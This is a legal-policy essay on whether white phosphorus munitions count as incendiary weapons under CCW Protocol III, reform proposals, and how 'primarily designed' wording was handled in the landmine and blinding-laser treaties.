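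The argument is weaker for phosphorus munitions in general than for the M825, whose design spreads smoke. Forensic Architecture lists setting targets on fire as one of four recognised military uses of phosphorus, alongside screening, signalling and illumination. If an army buys a grenade or mortar round for all four uses, its lawyers have to show that burning was not the main one.

**A white phosphorus shell counts as an incendiary weapon when soldiers use it to burn.** This reading relies on the word "incidental" in the exclusion, which hardly fits an effect the gunner wants. The exclusion therefore does not protect a crew that fires phosphorus to burn people. The drafters' understanding about good faith supports this view. It would also match the moral difference most people see between using phosphorus to hide a retreat and using it to burn a trench.

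The shell must still be "primarily designed" to burn, however, and the crew did not design it. A lawyer could argue that an army that trains its gunners to burn people with a shell has made burning part of the shell's purpose. That argument might work if the army had a standing doctrine of using the shell this way, but not if a crew improvised.

Fallujah also shows that the use-based test may not give a clear result even when the user has published a frank account of their intention. The gunners wrote that they fired phosphorus to frighten insurgents into the open, where high explosive would kill them. Their critics can say that people flee burning phosphorus because it burns them. An American lawyer can answer that the gunners wanted the insurgents to run, and that any burns were a by-product.

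**On this view, the shell is an incendiary weapon because burning is a foreseeable effect.** Anyone who fills a shell with phosphorus knows that it will burn whatever it lands on, so a designer who chooses to make smoke by scattering burning material has designed a weapon that sets fires, whatever its intended purpose. "Incidental" would then mean "minor", and the effect of 116 burning wedges over a housing district is not minor. The shell also burns by chemical reaction, as Article 1 requires.

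The foreseeability argument is the weakest of the three as an interpretation of the existing text. It makes the word "primarily" almost redundant, and would probably cover tracers, which are known to start grass fires. The history also counts against it, because the governments that exempted smoke had already been told what phosphorus does to people. At the 1974 conference in Lucerne, burn specialists testified that napalm and phosphorus burns were generally deeper and more painful than others, and some participants worried about leaving phosphorus out. Those who most dislike the result tend to ask for new wording. Panama, for example, said in 2021 that the definition "should focus on the effects that these weapons have on people". Foreseeability is a much better reason for amending Article 1 than for claiming that it already covers the shell.

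The table below applies the three readings to the firings described above.

| Firing | Always outside | Inside when used to burn | Inside because burning is foreseeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallujah, smoke at two breaches | Outside | Outside | Inside |
| Fallujah, "shake and bake" missions | Outside | Disputed | Inside |
| Gaza, shells over homes and the UN compound | Outside | Outside, if the aim was smoke | Inside |
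| Yohmor, March 2026 | Outside | Unknown, because Israel has not stated an aim | Inside |

The use-based reading makes a difference only to the trench missions in Fallujah, where the targets were fighters. It does not protect the families in Gaza if one accepts Israel's account of why it used white phosphorus.

### Who was bound

Protocol III did not bind the forces that fired the white phosphorus, so none of these readings settled whether they had broken it. The United States joined the protocol in January 2009, more than four years after the assault on Fallujah. Israel belongs to the convention but has never accepted Protocol III, and Lebanon's acceptance does not bind Israel.

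When the United States joined the protocol, it attached a reservation, a statement by which a state changes or excludes a treaty rule for itself. The reservation allows incendiary attacks, whether air-delivered or ground-launched, that the United States judges less harmful to civilians than the alternatives. American forces must still take all feasible precautions. The United States also added an understanding that commanders should be judged only on the information reasonably available to them at the time.

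The reservation replaces the protocol's only flat prohibition with a case-by-case judgement by the attacker. The argument for it is that a rule meant to protect civilians should not force an army to choose the weapon that kills more of them, and the example of the biological weapons plant shows that such cases are conceivable. The objection is that the drafters adopted a flat prohibition because they did not trust attackers to make this judgement in towns. Several European governments objected to the reservation. Human Rights Watch argues that it has worsened the protocol's shortcomings and hindered the growth of a norm against incendiary weapons.

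The reservation does not mention the definition, and it does not affect phosphorus shells as long as the United States considers them outside the protocol. It would matter if states widened the definition in Article 1. An amendment binds only the states that accept it, and the United States could accept a wider definition while keeping the same reservation. American forces could then still fire phosphorus into towns whenever their commanders judged it less harmful than the alternatives.

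### The rules that applied anyway

Customary law bound US and Israeli forces to the general duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution. Human Rights Watch bases its case against Israel on these duties, because an airburst scatters burning wedges over everyone in the area, soldiers and civilians alike.

The critics' most practical argument rests on the duty to take all feasible precautions. Israeli companies make smoke shells without phosphorus, including the M150, which the Israeli army has used before. If a commander can get the same screen from a shell that does not burn houses down, it is hard to see how choosing phosphorus meets that duty. An army might answer that the alternative was out of stock, or that phosphorus smoke works better against heat-sensing sights. The second answer is worth considering, because Human Rights Watch claims only "comparable visual screening properties"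 for the alternatives in its 2018 paper. But the army would have to provide evidence for either answer.

Defending white phosphorus shells as smoke shells helps an army under Protocol III but weakens its case under the general rule of proportionality. The army can count the smokescreen as a military advantage, but it can hardly count the fires, since it has said that it did not want them, so the fires count only as harm.

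For Fallujah, the relevant general rule was the ban on causing combatants unnecessary suffering. The gunners reported using phosphorus when they "could not get effects" with high explosive. That is close to the exception in the ICRC's Rule 85 for cases where no less harmful weapon would work. A critic could still ask whether the troops had other ways of clearing the trenches.

Some lawyers also invoke the Martens Clause, which dates from an 1899 convention and appears in the CCW's preamble. Under the clause, people remain protected by custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers a case. Britain argued before the International Court of Justice in the 1990s that the clause does not by itself make a weapon illegal, and that a customary rule against the weapon is still needed. Others treat humanity and conscience as independent legal standards.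 Human Rights Watch takes a middle position in its 2026 report, using the clause as a guide to where states need new law. States disagree so much about the clause's meaning that it probably cannot support more than that.

### Whether the definition caused the harm

Neither the US nor the Israeli army was bound by the protocol when it fired white phosphorus, so a better definition would not have made the shelling unlawful under it. The definition therefore did not directly cause the harm, although campaigners often present these cases as the result of a loophole.

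If both had been parties and Article 1 had covered the M825, even the weaker rule for ground-launched weapons would have forbidden many attacks on fighters in the middle of Gaza City, where few targets were clearly separate from civilians. But Article 2 restricts making a military objective "the object of attack by incendiary weapons", and a crew laying a smokescreen can say that it is hiding its own side, not attacking an objective. Opposing lawyers would reply that dropping burning felt on a district is an attack whatever its purpose. Lawyers would therefore still be arguing about the purpose of the firing, which the new definition was meant to make irrelevant. To stop dangerous smokescreens, states would have to rewrite the rule on use as well as the definition. Even clear coverage would not guarantee restraint, since Russia was a party during the thermite attacks in Syria.

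The indirect effects are harder to dismiss, because a treaty can influence states outside it by making a weapon disreputable. The American response to Fallujah suggests that officials felt some of this pressure. In 2004 the State Department insisted that phosphorus shells were legal but denied that troops had fired them at fighters. Officials would have had less reason to deny the practice if they had thought it unremarkable. This evidence is weak, however, because the denial may simply have been a mistake.

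Israel is a better test of whether stigma depends on legal coverage. After its conduct in Gaza was condemned, it began developing alternative smoke shells, and in 2013 it sharply restricted its use of white phosphorus. Human Rights Watch attributes the change partly to growing opposition at home and abroad, and said in 2018 that it knew of no reported Israeli use in Gaza since 2009. Some financial institutions have also refused to invest in white phosphorus munitions, which they group with landmines and chemical weapons. The legal definition of incendiary weapons excluded white phosphorus throughout, so the stigma did not depend on legal coverage.

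But Israel, which had no treaty obligation to stop, was firing white phosphorus again in October 2023. A definition that covered white phosphorus might have strengthened the stigma, because critics could have called the shells incendiary weapons without a legal argument about the term. It might also have led armies to buy other smoke shells decades earlier. Both effects are plausible, but they would have depended on governments that had declined to join even the existing, narrower protocol.

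## Proposals to define incendiary weapons by their effects

After the shelling of Gaza in 2008–09, Human Rights Watch and the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School began a campaign to rewrite Article 1. Their *Memorandum to CCW Delegates* (2010) proposed to classify a munition as an incendiary weapon if it "tends to have the substantial effect" of burning people and starting fires by chemical combustion, regardless of what its maker intended it for or what soldiers usually use it for.

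Under Article 1, by contrast, a maker's own description can help keep a shell outside the protocol. The memorandum cites the Pine Bluff Arsenal in the United States, which assembles a version of the M825 and describes itself in its mission statement as a facility for "smoke munitions".

### The replacement wording

Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Strengthening the Humanitarian Protections of Protocol III on Incendiary Weapons* (2011) later made a fuller proposal, which would define incendiary weapons by their effects and narrow the exclusion for munitions with "incidental" incendiary effects. Smoke shells, flares and tracers would fall outside the protocol only if their incendiary effects were both minimal and incidental. An army can plausibly call the burning from a phosphorus smoke shell incidental because it fired the shell to produce smoke, but it would struggle to argue that 116 burning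 wedges have only a minimal incendiary effect.

The proposal also includes a use-based test, which would bar soldiers from deliberately using an exempt munition as an incendiary weapon. A crew that fired flares into a thatched village to burn it down would break the rule even though the flares were exempt. The test would settle the dispute about the Fallujah trenches for any munition, however mild its effects.

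In their 2026 report, the two organisations call phosphorus shells "weapons with incendiary effects" and ask states to regulate them alongside incendiary weapons. A government can use this term to condemn the shells without first claiming that Article 1 covers them.

### A full ban or a ban in populated areas

A new definition would achieve little without stricter rules on use. Human Rights Watch and IHRC preferred a complete ban, partly because it would remove arguments about where civilians are. After Fallujah, some analysts argued that the areas under fire were not "concentrations of civilians" because most residents had fled. A ban would also protect soldiers and give armies less reason to keep stocks that someone might misuse. In 1984 El Salvador's defence ministry admitted having napalm bombs but denied knowing whether anyone had used them.

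If states would not accept a complete ban, the two organisations wanted them to at least forbid all incendiary weapons in concentrations of civilians, whether delivered by aircraft or artillery. The French and German military manuals already did so, and Indonesia had proposed a similar rule in 1979. Outside those areas, an incendiary attack would be presumed unlawful unless the attacker could show that the expected military advantage substantially outweighed the risk to civilians. States could also forbid using these weapons against soldiers. A British minister told Parliament in 2009 that white phosphorus was lawful but that forces should not use it against people, "and certainly not in a civilian environment". Britain could evidently accept limits on the use of white phosphorus shells without reclassifying them as incendiary weapons.

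The choice between these rules affects how broad a definition states will accept. The governments that wanted a total ban in 1979 kept their definition narrow, whereas Human Rights Watch and IHRC asked for both a total ban and a broad definition. An army would then lose every munition the definition covered, so it would have good reason to contest each classification. Under a ban limited to populated areas, it would lose only some uses of those munitions, so a broad definition would restrict it less. By 2026 the organisations had extended their preferred rule to cover production, transfer and stockpiling as well as use.

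### Four munitions and a threshold

An effects-based definition cannot depend on the result of a particular firing. A phosphorus shell that bursts over a lake may burn nothing, and a gun crew has to know before firing whether the rules restrict its ammunition. The words "tends to" in the 2010 proposal address this by referring to typical effects, but typical effects depend on the surroundings. The M825 does far more damage over a district of houses than over a snowfield. Drafters would have to specify the surroundings, and a populated area is the sensible choice for a rule meant to protect civilians.

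On that basis, a white phosphorus shell clearly counts as an incendiary weapon. It scatters burning material over more than a hectare, which is substantial by any reasonable definition. Some soldiers already classify white phosphorus as an incendiary. Australia's 1994 guide for commanders repeated the protocol's design-based definition but still listed white phosphorus among incendiaries.

Tracer rounds would probably remain exempt because any fires they start are incidental to their purpose and the burning charge in each bullet is small. But a machine gun can fire hundreds of tracers in a few minutes, and on dry grass their combined effect may not be minimal. The exemption works only if the drafters measure the effect of a single round rather than a whole burst. A gunner who fired tracers into a barn to burn it would still break the proposed rule on intentional use.

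High-explosive shells are a harder problem, because armies would never accept a definition that made most of their artillery ammunition incendiary. In a long bombardment, these shells may burn down more houses than phosphorus. A detonation is also a chemical reaction, so the 2010 proposal's reference to "chemical combustion" may not exclude high-explosive shells.

Keeping Article 1's requirement that the heat come from "a substance delivered on the target" would partly prevent an effects-based definition from covering ordinary explosive shells. Many of the fires that follow an explosion start when blast or fragments break gas pipes, stoves or electrical wiring, which the shell did not deliver. Some fires do start from the explosion's own heat, and in those cases the definition would have to exclude the shell through the word "substantial". That threshold would need to exclude the brief flash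 of an explosive but include felt wedges that burn for minutes. The difference between the two is large, so over-inclusion is manageable if the drafters address it in the text.

Thermobaric weapons are closer to the borderline of any effects-based definition. They deliver the fuel that burns, and people near the cloud suffer burns as well as blast injuries. An effect can be substantial without being the largest, so the 2010 wording would probably cover these weapons even if blast caused most of the deaths. However, the 2011 proposal rewrites only the exclusion for incidental effects. If the separate exclusion for combined-effects munitions remained, a government could still argue that a thermobaric rocket was designed for blast and that its heat was not specifically meant to burn people, so the designer's purpose would again decide whether the weapon was covered. A manufacturer might also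 try to bring a phosphorus round within that exclusion by adding enough explosive to call it a fragmentation shell.

Replacing "substantial" with "main" would avoid some of these disputes but would defeat the purpose of the amendment. Human Rights Watch and IHRC cite the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons as a precedent for looking at effects. That opinion described poison weapons as those whose "prime, or even exclusive, effect" is to poison or asphyxiate. An army could say that the prime effect of an M825 is smoke, so the court's formula would leave the shell outside the protocol, as "primarily designed" does now.

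Someone would have to decide whether a munition's effects were substantial. The 2010 memorandum puts the burden on states to show that the effects are minimal and incidental, but it names no body to judge whether a state has done so. In practice, lawyers for the army that owns the shell would judge first, as they do under the existing text. Under an effects-based definition, however, outsiders could check their answer, because an independent laboratory can measure how long a wedge burns and what it ignites without seeing the owner's design papers. States could reduce disputes further by agreeing on numerical limits, such as a maximum weight of burning material or burning time, although manufacturers could then design shells that fell just below them.

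### Smoke for troops

The most practical military objection to the amendment is that soldiers need phosphorus smoke. It hides people from view, and the 2010 memorandum itself describes it as impenetrable to infrared optics and "especially effective for protecting tanks from guided missiles", so a crew that could not use it might be easier to kill.

The proposed exemption is meant to let armies keep using other kinds of smoke. According to Human Rights Watch and IHRC, some 155 mm smoke projectiles have much less intense incendiary effects than phosphorus ones, and Israel's M150 shell contains no phosphorus. These less harmful munitions seem to be an adequate replacement for hiding infantry from an enemy using binoculars. The evidence is weaker for tanks, because Human Rights Watch claims only that the alternatives provide comparable visual screening.

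How much this matters depends on the rule that accompanies the definition. A complete ban would stop a tank crew from using phosphorus even in open desert, where few civilians could be hurt, while a ban limited to populated areas would still allow it there. The hard case is a tank under missile attack in an inhabited street, where the crew has the greatest need for smoke and the residents are most exposed to the fire.

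### Would armies use something worse?

Governments have also defended incendiary munitions by arguing that the alternatives would kill more people. In April 2009 the Israeli military said that its smoke munitions in Gaza had "in many cases" removed the need for explosive munitions, which would have been considerably more dangerous. The American reservation to Protocol III rests on the same argument.

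This argument is unconvincing for phosphorus smoke because it compares phosphorus with high explosive. A commander who wants a smokescreen can choose another smoke shell, which the proposal would still allow. The argument is stronger when an army wants the heat itself, as in the American example of destroying a biological weapons plant. Seventeen states objected to the American reservation, but one of them, Britain, noted that it might be permissible if it covered only such facilities. Drafters could write an exception for those facilities without reserving a general right to burn targets in towns.

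Human Rights Watch and IHRC's proposed presumption of illegality could prohibit an incendiary attack while allowing a more harmful one with explosives, which is the result the objectors fear. The presumption is stricter than the ordinary rule of proportionality because the military advantage must substantially outweigh the risk. Suppose a commander outside a town can attack a depot with explosives or with fire, and expects fire to hurt fewer civilians. If the advantage is only moderate, the explosive attack might be lawful and the incendiary attack unlawful. The drafters could fix this by letting the attacker rebut the presumption with evidence that every feasible alternative was worse, though that would restore some of the discretion that the United States claims in its reservation.

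### Compliance

A sceptic could call the wording of Article 1 a distraction, because armies break existing rules. The thermite attacks in Syria involved weapons that the protocol clearly covers and a coalition that included a party to it. Extending rules that governments disregard to cover phosphorus would not obviously protect anyone.

Human Rights Watch and IHRC reply that a broader and simpler prohibition would strengthen the stigma against these weapons, including among armed groups and states that have not joined. They also argue that reducing stocks would prevent some misuse, because armies cannot misuse weapons they do not have. The second argument is more persuasive, but it applies mainly to a full ban, which is the hardest version to negotiate.

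The objection also leaves out a practical benefit of a clearer definition. When a party to the protocol fires phosphorus, critics first have to argue about whether the shell counts as an incendiary weapon, whereas they can begin with whether the attack broke the rule when Russian aircraft drop thermite on a town. A clearer definition would remove that preliminary argument, which is a modest gain.

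### The attempt to reopen Protocol III

When the conference closed in 1980, several governments, including Mexico, Egypt, Finland and Syria, recommended using the convention's review mechanism to improve the protocol. The first review conference did not meet for another 15 years, and it concentrated on anti-personnel mines. The conferences of 2001 and 2006 dealt with explosive remnants of war, anti-vehicle mines and cluster munitions.

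In 2011 Human Rights Watch and IHRC asked the next review conference to approve a mandate to adopt amendments to Protocol III by the end of 2012. States did not do this, but they recorded their concerns about incendiary weapons in the final reports of the convention's meetings from 2011 to 2021. In 2017 Protocol III became a separate item on the agenda of the annual meeting, a further step that Human Rights Watch welcomed. It was on the agenda again in 2018, and then Russia blocked its renewal.

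Later requests were more modest. Human Rights Watch and IHRC (2020) asked states to put Protocol III on the agenda of the 2021 review conference and to set aside time that year to discuss it. At the conference, Ireland proposed only that the chair hold informal consultations on how states were implementing the protocol and how to persuade more states to join, which would have left the definition unchanged. Many states supported this or some other form of dedicated discussion, but states have never reached consensus, largely because of Russian opposition, according to Human Rights Watch.

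Reports that Israel had used white phosphorus in Gaza and Lebanon after October 2023 did not break the deadlock either. Palestine, speaking for 63 countries at the 2023 meeting, expressed alarm at the reported use. In 2024 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Costa Rica, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway, the Philippines and Switzerland submitted a joint paper on incendiary weapons and "uses of weapons with incidental incendiary effects". They kept the protocol's distinction between the two and criticised how armies use the excluded weapons, so a government could support the wording without agreeing to a new definition.

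The 2025 annual meeting dealt only with procedure, but states submitted five working papers on Protocol III. The European Union and eight other countries, including Norway and Ukraine, wanted the protocol back on the agenda. The ten countries that wrote the 2024 paper asked for a discussion at the 2026 Review Conference and informal consultations between meetings. Canada, Ireland and the United Kingdom also submitted papers in support of discussions.

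The consensus rule only partly explains why the protocol has not been amended. Human Rights Watch counted at least 27 states that called for dedicated discussions between 2021 and 2025, but only about ten, including Mexico, Panama and the Philippines, that urged amending the law to close the protocol's loopholes. Most of the 117 states that were party to Protocol III by August 2026 had not asked for any change to its text. Russia's opposition prevented a discussion that might have won more support for an amendment, but nobody knows whether a majority would have voted for an effects-based definition.

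### The 2026 Review Conference

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 with a dispute about who could speak. The day before, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold 2026) reported that diplomats expected Russia to object to the long-standing practice of letting observer organisations, including the European Union, speak. *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (Arete News 2026) reported that Russia blocked adoption of the agenda at the opening session, disrupting the talks. Human Rights Watch had urged states to agree at the conference to set aside time to discuss Protocol III's definitions, which would also have needed every government's consent, including Russia's.

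The conference agreed on further work on autonomous weapons only after the majority had given up most of what it wanted. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes delegates replacing "negotiate" with "elaborate" at about 3:30 a.m. because Russia would not accept the stronger word.

The existing wording of Article 1 is hard to change because an amendment requires consensus, as adopting the definition did in 1980, so any government content with it can block a replacement. Armies have since bought shells and written legal opinions on the assumption that phosphorus smoke is exempt, so a change now would burden them more than a broader definition would have in 1980. An amendment would also bind only the states that accepted it, so two definitions could be in force at once, and the same shell could count as an incendiary weapon for one army and a smoke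 munition for its ally.

Human Rights Watch now advises states to take the matter outside the convention, either to the disarmament committee of the UN General Assembly, which can decide by vote, or to an independent meeting of interested governments. States that wanted an effects-based definition could then write one without Russia's consent. But Russia, Israel and the United States could decline to join the resulting treaty, in which case their treaty obligations on phosphorus shells would not change.

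## Landmine treaties with and without the word "primarily"

Governments have already removed the word "primarily" from one weapon definition by negotiating outside the CCW, as campaigners now propose for incendiary weapons. The CCW's mines protocol, *Amended Protocol II*, dates from May 1996, and the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines entirely, followed in September 1997. Under the protocol, a mine is anti-personnel if it is "primarily designed" to explode through a person's presence, proximity or contact. The Ottawa definition, as reproduced by the UN's mine action service UNMAS, uses only "designed" and otherwise keeps the same test. Both definitions also require that the mine will incapacitate, injure or kill.

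Both mine treaties define a mine by how it is designed to be set off, whereas Protocol III defines an incendiary weapon by what it is designed to do to its target.

### Why "primarily" went in

Armies often fit anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices, which detonate the mine when an enemy soldier tries to lift or defuse it. Because a person triggers the device, an unqualified definition of anti-personnel mines could include many anti-tank mines. On 3 May 1996, the day the conference adopted the protocol, Germany read out a statement for itself and 19 other states, including the United States, Britain, France and Canada. According to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the (First Part) of the 14th Meeting* (1996), they said "primarily" had been included to clarify that anti-vehicle mines did not become anti-personnel mines merely because they had anti-handling devices. Austria declared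 the same understanding when it joined the protocol in July 1998, according to Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database.

But nothing in the word "primarily" limits it to anti-handling devices. In *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, Maslen and Herby (1998) call the 1996 definition unnecessarily ambiguous and say that even some governments that wanted to keep it agreed. Both worked for the ICRC, which had strongly opposed the wording. They explain that the ICRC feared a government could claim some other "primary" purpose for a munition that was clearly an anti-personnel mine.

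American "mixed" systems show how such a claim might have worked. Their canisters hold both anti-tank and anti-personnel mines. If the anti-personnel mines are there to keep soldiers away from the anti-tank mines, a government could argue that their primary purpose is to protect the anti-tank mines.

### How it came out

Austria wrote the first draft of the Ottawa treaty in late 1996 and copied the CCW definition, including "primarily". In February 1997, representatives of 111 governments discussed the draft in Vienna and divided about evenly over the wording. The ICRC and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), a coalition of campaign groups, pressed for the word to be deleted, and the governments most active in the process increasingly agreed. Austria's second draft, in March, removed the word and added a sentence exempting anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices, in language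 mirroring the German statement of 1996.

The drafters sensibly dropped a vague qualifier that might have exempted any mine with a second purpose, and instead named the one device that twenty governments had said the qualifier was meant for. Britain and Sweden were still uneasy that the two treaties would define the same weapon differently, and indicated that they might want to discuss the definition further.

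The final negotiations took place in Oslo that September. The rules allowed a two-thirds vote where consensus failed, and only states that had endorsed the aim of a ban could vote. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States had made a revised definition one of its conditions for signing. It proposed to protect its mixed systems by treating them as anti-handling devices. Australia proposed exempting mines whose effects could be limited to combatants. The conference accepted neither proposal, in Australia's case partly because delegates did not believe any such mine existed.

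The ICRC's *"Anti-vehicle" mines with sensitive fuses* (2006), which collects governments' positions, quotes a later statement by Norway, which hosted the conference, that there had been "strong support for not including the term primarily". In the same statement, Norway maintained that by omitting the word, the negotiators had made clear that the treaty covered mines "functioning as anti-personnel mines" as well as those designed mainly for that purpose. Other governments disputed this second claim.

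### The exemption for anti-handling devices

The ICBL called the new exemption "the major weakness in the treaty", because someone who bumps into a mine may set off its anti-handling device. The draft defined such a device as one that activates when somebody attempts "to tamper with the mine". Britain proposed adding "or otherwise disturb", which would have extended the exemption to devices that react to accidental contact. Norway proposed inserting "intentionally" before "disturb", and Britain accepted the next day.

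According to Human Rights Watch's *Antivehicle Mines with Sensitive Fuzes or Antihandling Devices* (2002), Australia then asked the conference to recognise a clear consensus that anti-vehicle mines functioning as anti-personnel mines were prohibited, and nobody objected. The deputy head of the ICBL delegation wrote this account, so it comes from one side of the later dispute. Maslen and Herby partly corroborate it, reporting that several states invoked a "doctrine of the innocent act", under which a mechanism that detonates at a mere touch is not an anti-handling device. The lack of objections in committee is weak evidence of agreement, especially as Britain and France later took a different view.

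The exemption does not cover a mine whose main fuze is sensitive enough for a person to set off, because the main fuze is used to attack the target rather than to guard the mine. Whether the treaty bans such a mine depends on the meaning of "designed".

### A tilt rod on an anti-tank mine

The TMRP-6 is a Yugoslav anti-tank mine that armies can set up in two ways. With its pressure fuze, it explodes under a weight of roughly 150 to 360 kilograms, so a person walking over it should not set it off. Soldiers can also attach a tilt rod, a mast that stands up from the mine and fires it when pushed over. Any part of a tank's hull can then set off the mine by hitting the rod, even if the tracks miss the mine.

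The tilt rod needs a push of only about 1.5 kilograms. Because it works as a lever, a light push near the top is enough, so a farmer walking through tall crops could activate it. The ICRC's *Report on the Technical Expert Meeting on anti-vehicle mines with sensitive fuses* (2001) records that experts found it difficult to imagine a tilt rod that served its military purpose but that a person could not activate.

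The table shows how the two treaties treat this mine and several others. A mine's classification depends on what its designer wanted to set it off under the purpose reading, and on what will actually set it off under the function reading.

| Mine | 1996 protocol | Ottawa, purpose reading | Ottawa, function reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small mine that a footstep is meant to set off | Covered | Covered | Covered |
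| Mine meant mainly for vehicles but also for people | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| TMRP-6 with pressure fuze only | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| TMRP-6 with tilt rod | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Anti-tank mine that also explodes if someone tries to lift it | Not covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| Anti-tank mine that also explodes if someone brushes against it | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

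If "designed" refers to purpose, deleting "primarily" affected only mines that their makers intended for use against both vehicles and people. The treaty covers tilt-rod mines and mines with oversensitive anti-handling devices only if "designed" also refers to something other than purpose.

### Two meanings of "designed"

France defended the purpose reading in 2003 by arguing that defining a weapon by its effects instead of its design was contrary to the law of armed conflict. That is too sweeping, since the CCW's protocol on undetectable fragments refers to a weapon's "primary effect". Britain made a better argument. It accepted that the Ottawa treaty's definition was broader than the 1996 one, and that the treaty banned a mine if "any part of the design purpose" was for a person to detonate it. But it denied that "designed to" meant "capable of", because that reading could cover every munition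 that a person might detonate in rare circumstances. The Czech foreign ministry similarly argued that contact with a person can activate any mine.

The ICRC replied that "design" refers to how a mine is built, not to the maker's intent or the label on the mine. If a person can easily detonate a mine, "this is the result of its design". The ICRC added that the purpose reading leads to an absurd result, because the treaty would forbid maiming someone with a small anti-personnel mine but allow it with an anti-vehicle mine containing far more explosive. New Zealand agreed with the ICRC's conclusion but conceded that the purpose reading "may have a literal basis". It rejected that reading because states could lay very sensitive mines and defend them as designed for vehicles.

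Human Rights Watch's *Mines with Sensitive Fuzes and Sensitive Antihandling Devices* (2006) counted 24 states in favour of the function reading, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Norway and South Africa, and four against it: Britain, France, Denmark and Japan. Japan objected partly because it wanted the CCW to deal with anti-vehicle mines. Most of the treaty's members had taken no public position, so the 24 did not establish an agreed interpretation.

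The function reading fits the treaty's aim better, but it needs a threshold to answer Britain's objection. The ICRC's version depends on the word "easily", which does not appear in the definition. For pressure fuzes, some of the experts who met in 2001 recommended a minimum of 150 kilograms. One argument was that the lightest military vehicle, a motorcycle, weighs 175 to 225 kilograms with a 75-kilogram soldier on it. Others objected that a fuze's sensitivity in the field can differ greatly from the manufacturer's figure, and that some reconnaissance vehicles press on soft ground less than a person does. Engineers can partly solve that problem by making the fuze respond only to weight spread over a wide area, as one existing mine does. For anti-handling devices, the experts could not recommend any design standard, because a deliberate attempt to move a mine and an accidental knock may affect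 the mechanism in the same way.

Some legislatures settled the matter in their own law. Zambia's 2003 act covers any mine that a tripwire, a breakwire or a weight under 150 kilograms "can" detonate. Canada's act covers mines "designed, altered or intended" to be exploded by a person, so it includes mines that soldiers modify after manufacture.

The maker's purpose is particularly hard to prove for improvised mines, because they come without specifications or procurement papers. The Oslo negotiators accepted that the treaty covers an improvised device if it functions as an anti-personnel mine. An investigator can examine the trigger of such a device without knowing who built it or why. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) reports known or suspected contamination from improvised mines in at least 25 member states.

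### What armies did with their stocks

States' policies and stockpiles did not always match the reading they supported. Britain rejected the function reading but told the CCW that tripwires, breakwires and tilt rods were unacceptable on anti-tank mines. Sweden declined to say whether the treaty banned sensitive fuzes, yet in 2001 it forbade its forces to take two types of vehicle mine out of storage without removing the tripwires. Slovenia endorsed the function reading while holding 8,228 TMRP-6 mines with both kinds of fuze. Brazil endorsed it too, although Human Rights Watch had listed among Brazil's reported stocks an anti-vehicle mine that went off at 60 to 140 kilograms, a range that includes the weight of most adults.

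Some governments acted on the function reading. Slovakia began destroying 8,954 tilt-rod mines in 2004, keeping 100 for training and research. Hungary withdrew 400,000 from service and had destroyed 40,000 of them by the end of 2003. There is less evidence of a change in production. One manufacturer stopped developing a mine with breakwires, but a Czech company offered tripwire mines for sale, and the Czech government maintained that using them did not violate the treaty.

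Military usefulness seems to explain these choices better than the wording does. The experts in 2001 could find no specific military purpose for tripwires on anti-vehicle mines, and several said states should remove them from their arsenals. Tilt rods were harder to give up because they let a mine attack the full width of a tank and work in snow and ice, where battery-powered fuzes are less reliable. Many experts thought armies still needed anti-handling devices. Most of this evidence is two decades old, and governments rarely published the technical details outsiders would need to check their claims.

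States destroyed ordinary anti-personnel mines on a far larger scale. By 2026, 94 countries had finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in total, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Deleting "primarily" probably had little to do with this, because the 1996 definition already covered mines designed to be set off by a footstep. The 1996 protocol only restricted such mines, whereas the Ottawa Convention banned them and required states to destroy their stockpiles.

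### The withdrawals of 2025–26

Five states have since left the Ottawa Convention, for reasons unrelated to its definition. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawals in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that they attributed their decisions to Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia never joined the convention, and its neighbours concluded that they might need anti-personnel mines to defend themselves. Ukraine says it has suspended the treaty for the duration of the war, but Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow this. The convention still has 162 members.

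The departing states wanted to be free to use a weapon that both definitions cover. Neither restoring "primarily" nor adopting the purpose reading would have given them that freedom. Estonia had even sided with the function reading in 2006, saying that armies should not use mines with tripwires, breakwires or tilt rods.

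## Laser, cluster munition and chemical weapon definitions

CCW members agreed by consensus to remove the word "primarily" from a draft ban on blinding lasers two years before the Ottawa Convention dropped it. The treaties on cluster munitions (2008) and chemical weapons (1993) also refer to purpose, but they give an owner less room to escape the rules by describing a weapon favourably.

### Blinding lasers

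In 1986, Sweden and Switzerland first tried to restrict lasers that blind people, when most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. Doswald-Beck's *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996), a history by an ICRC lawyer who followed the talks, describes how the wording developed. In 1994 Sweden proposed forbidding the use of laser beams against people "with the intention or expected result" of seriously damaging their eyesight. The ICRC's draft left out both intention and foreseeability, and would have banned blinding as a method of warfare, whatever the weapon. Several governments would accept a ban on blinding only if it named lasers. By January 1995 the chairman's draft had a clause on laser weapons "primarily designed to blind".

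The United States was then the only delegation opposed to any protocol. Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* quotes the US delegate Michael Matheson as saying that the difficulties for legitimate military lasers outweighed "any arguable humanitarian benefits". In September, after a critical report from Human Rights Watch and a letter from 51 members of Congress, the Pentagon announced that it would support a ban on lasers "specifically designed" to blind permanently. The American delegation then proposed replacing "primarily designed" with "specifically designed".

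Delegates disagreed about what "specifically" meant. The United States said it covered lasers that had other functions besides blinding people. France understood it as "exclusively", and Britain preferred "primarily". The ICRC argued that a ban should not depend on an ambiguous word that was hard to translate, and urged delegates to write the American meaning into the text, which they did. Article 1 of Protocol IV prohibits laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, whether as their only combat function or "as one of their combat functions".

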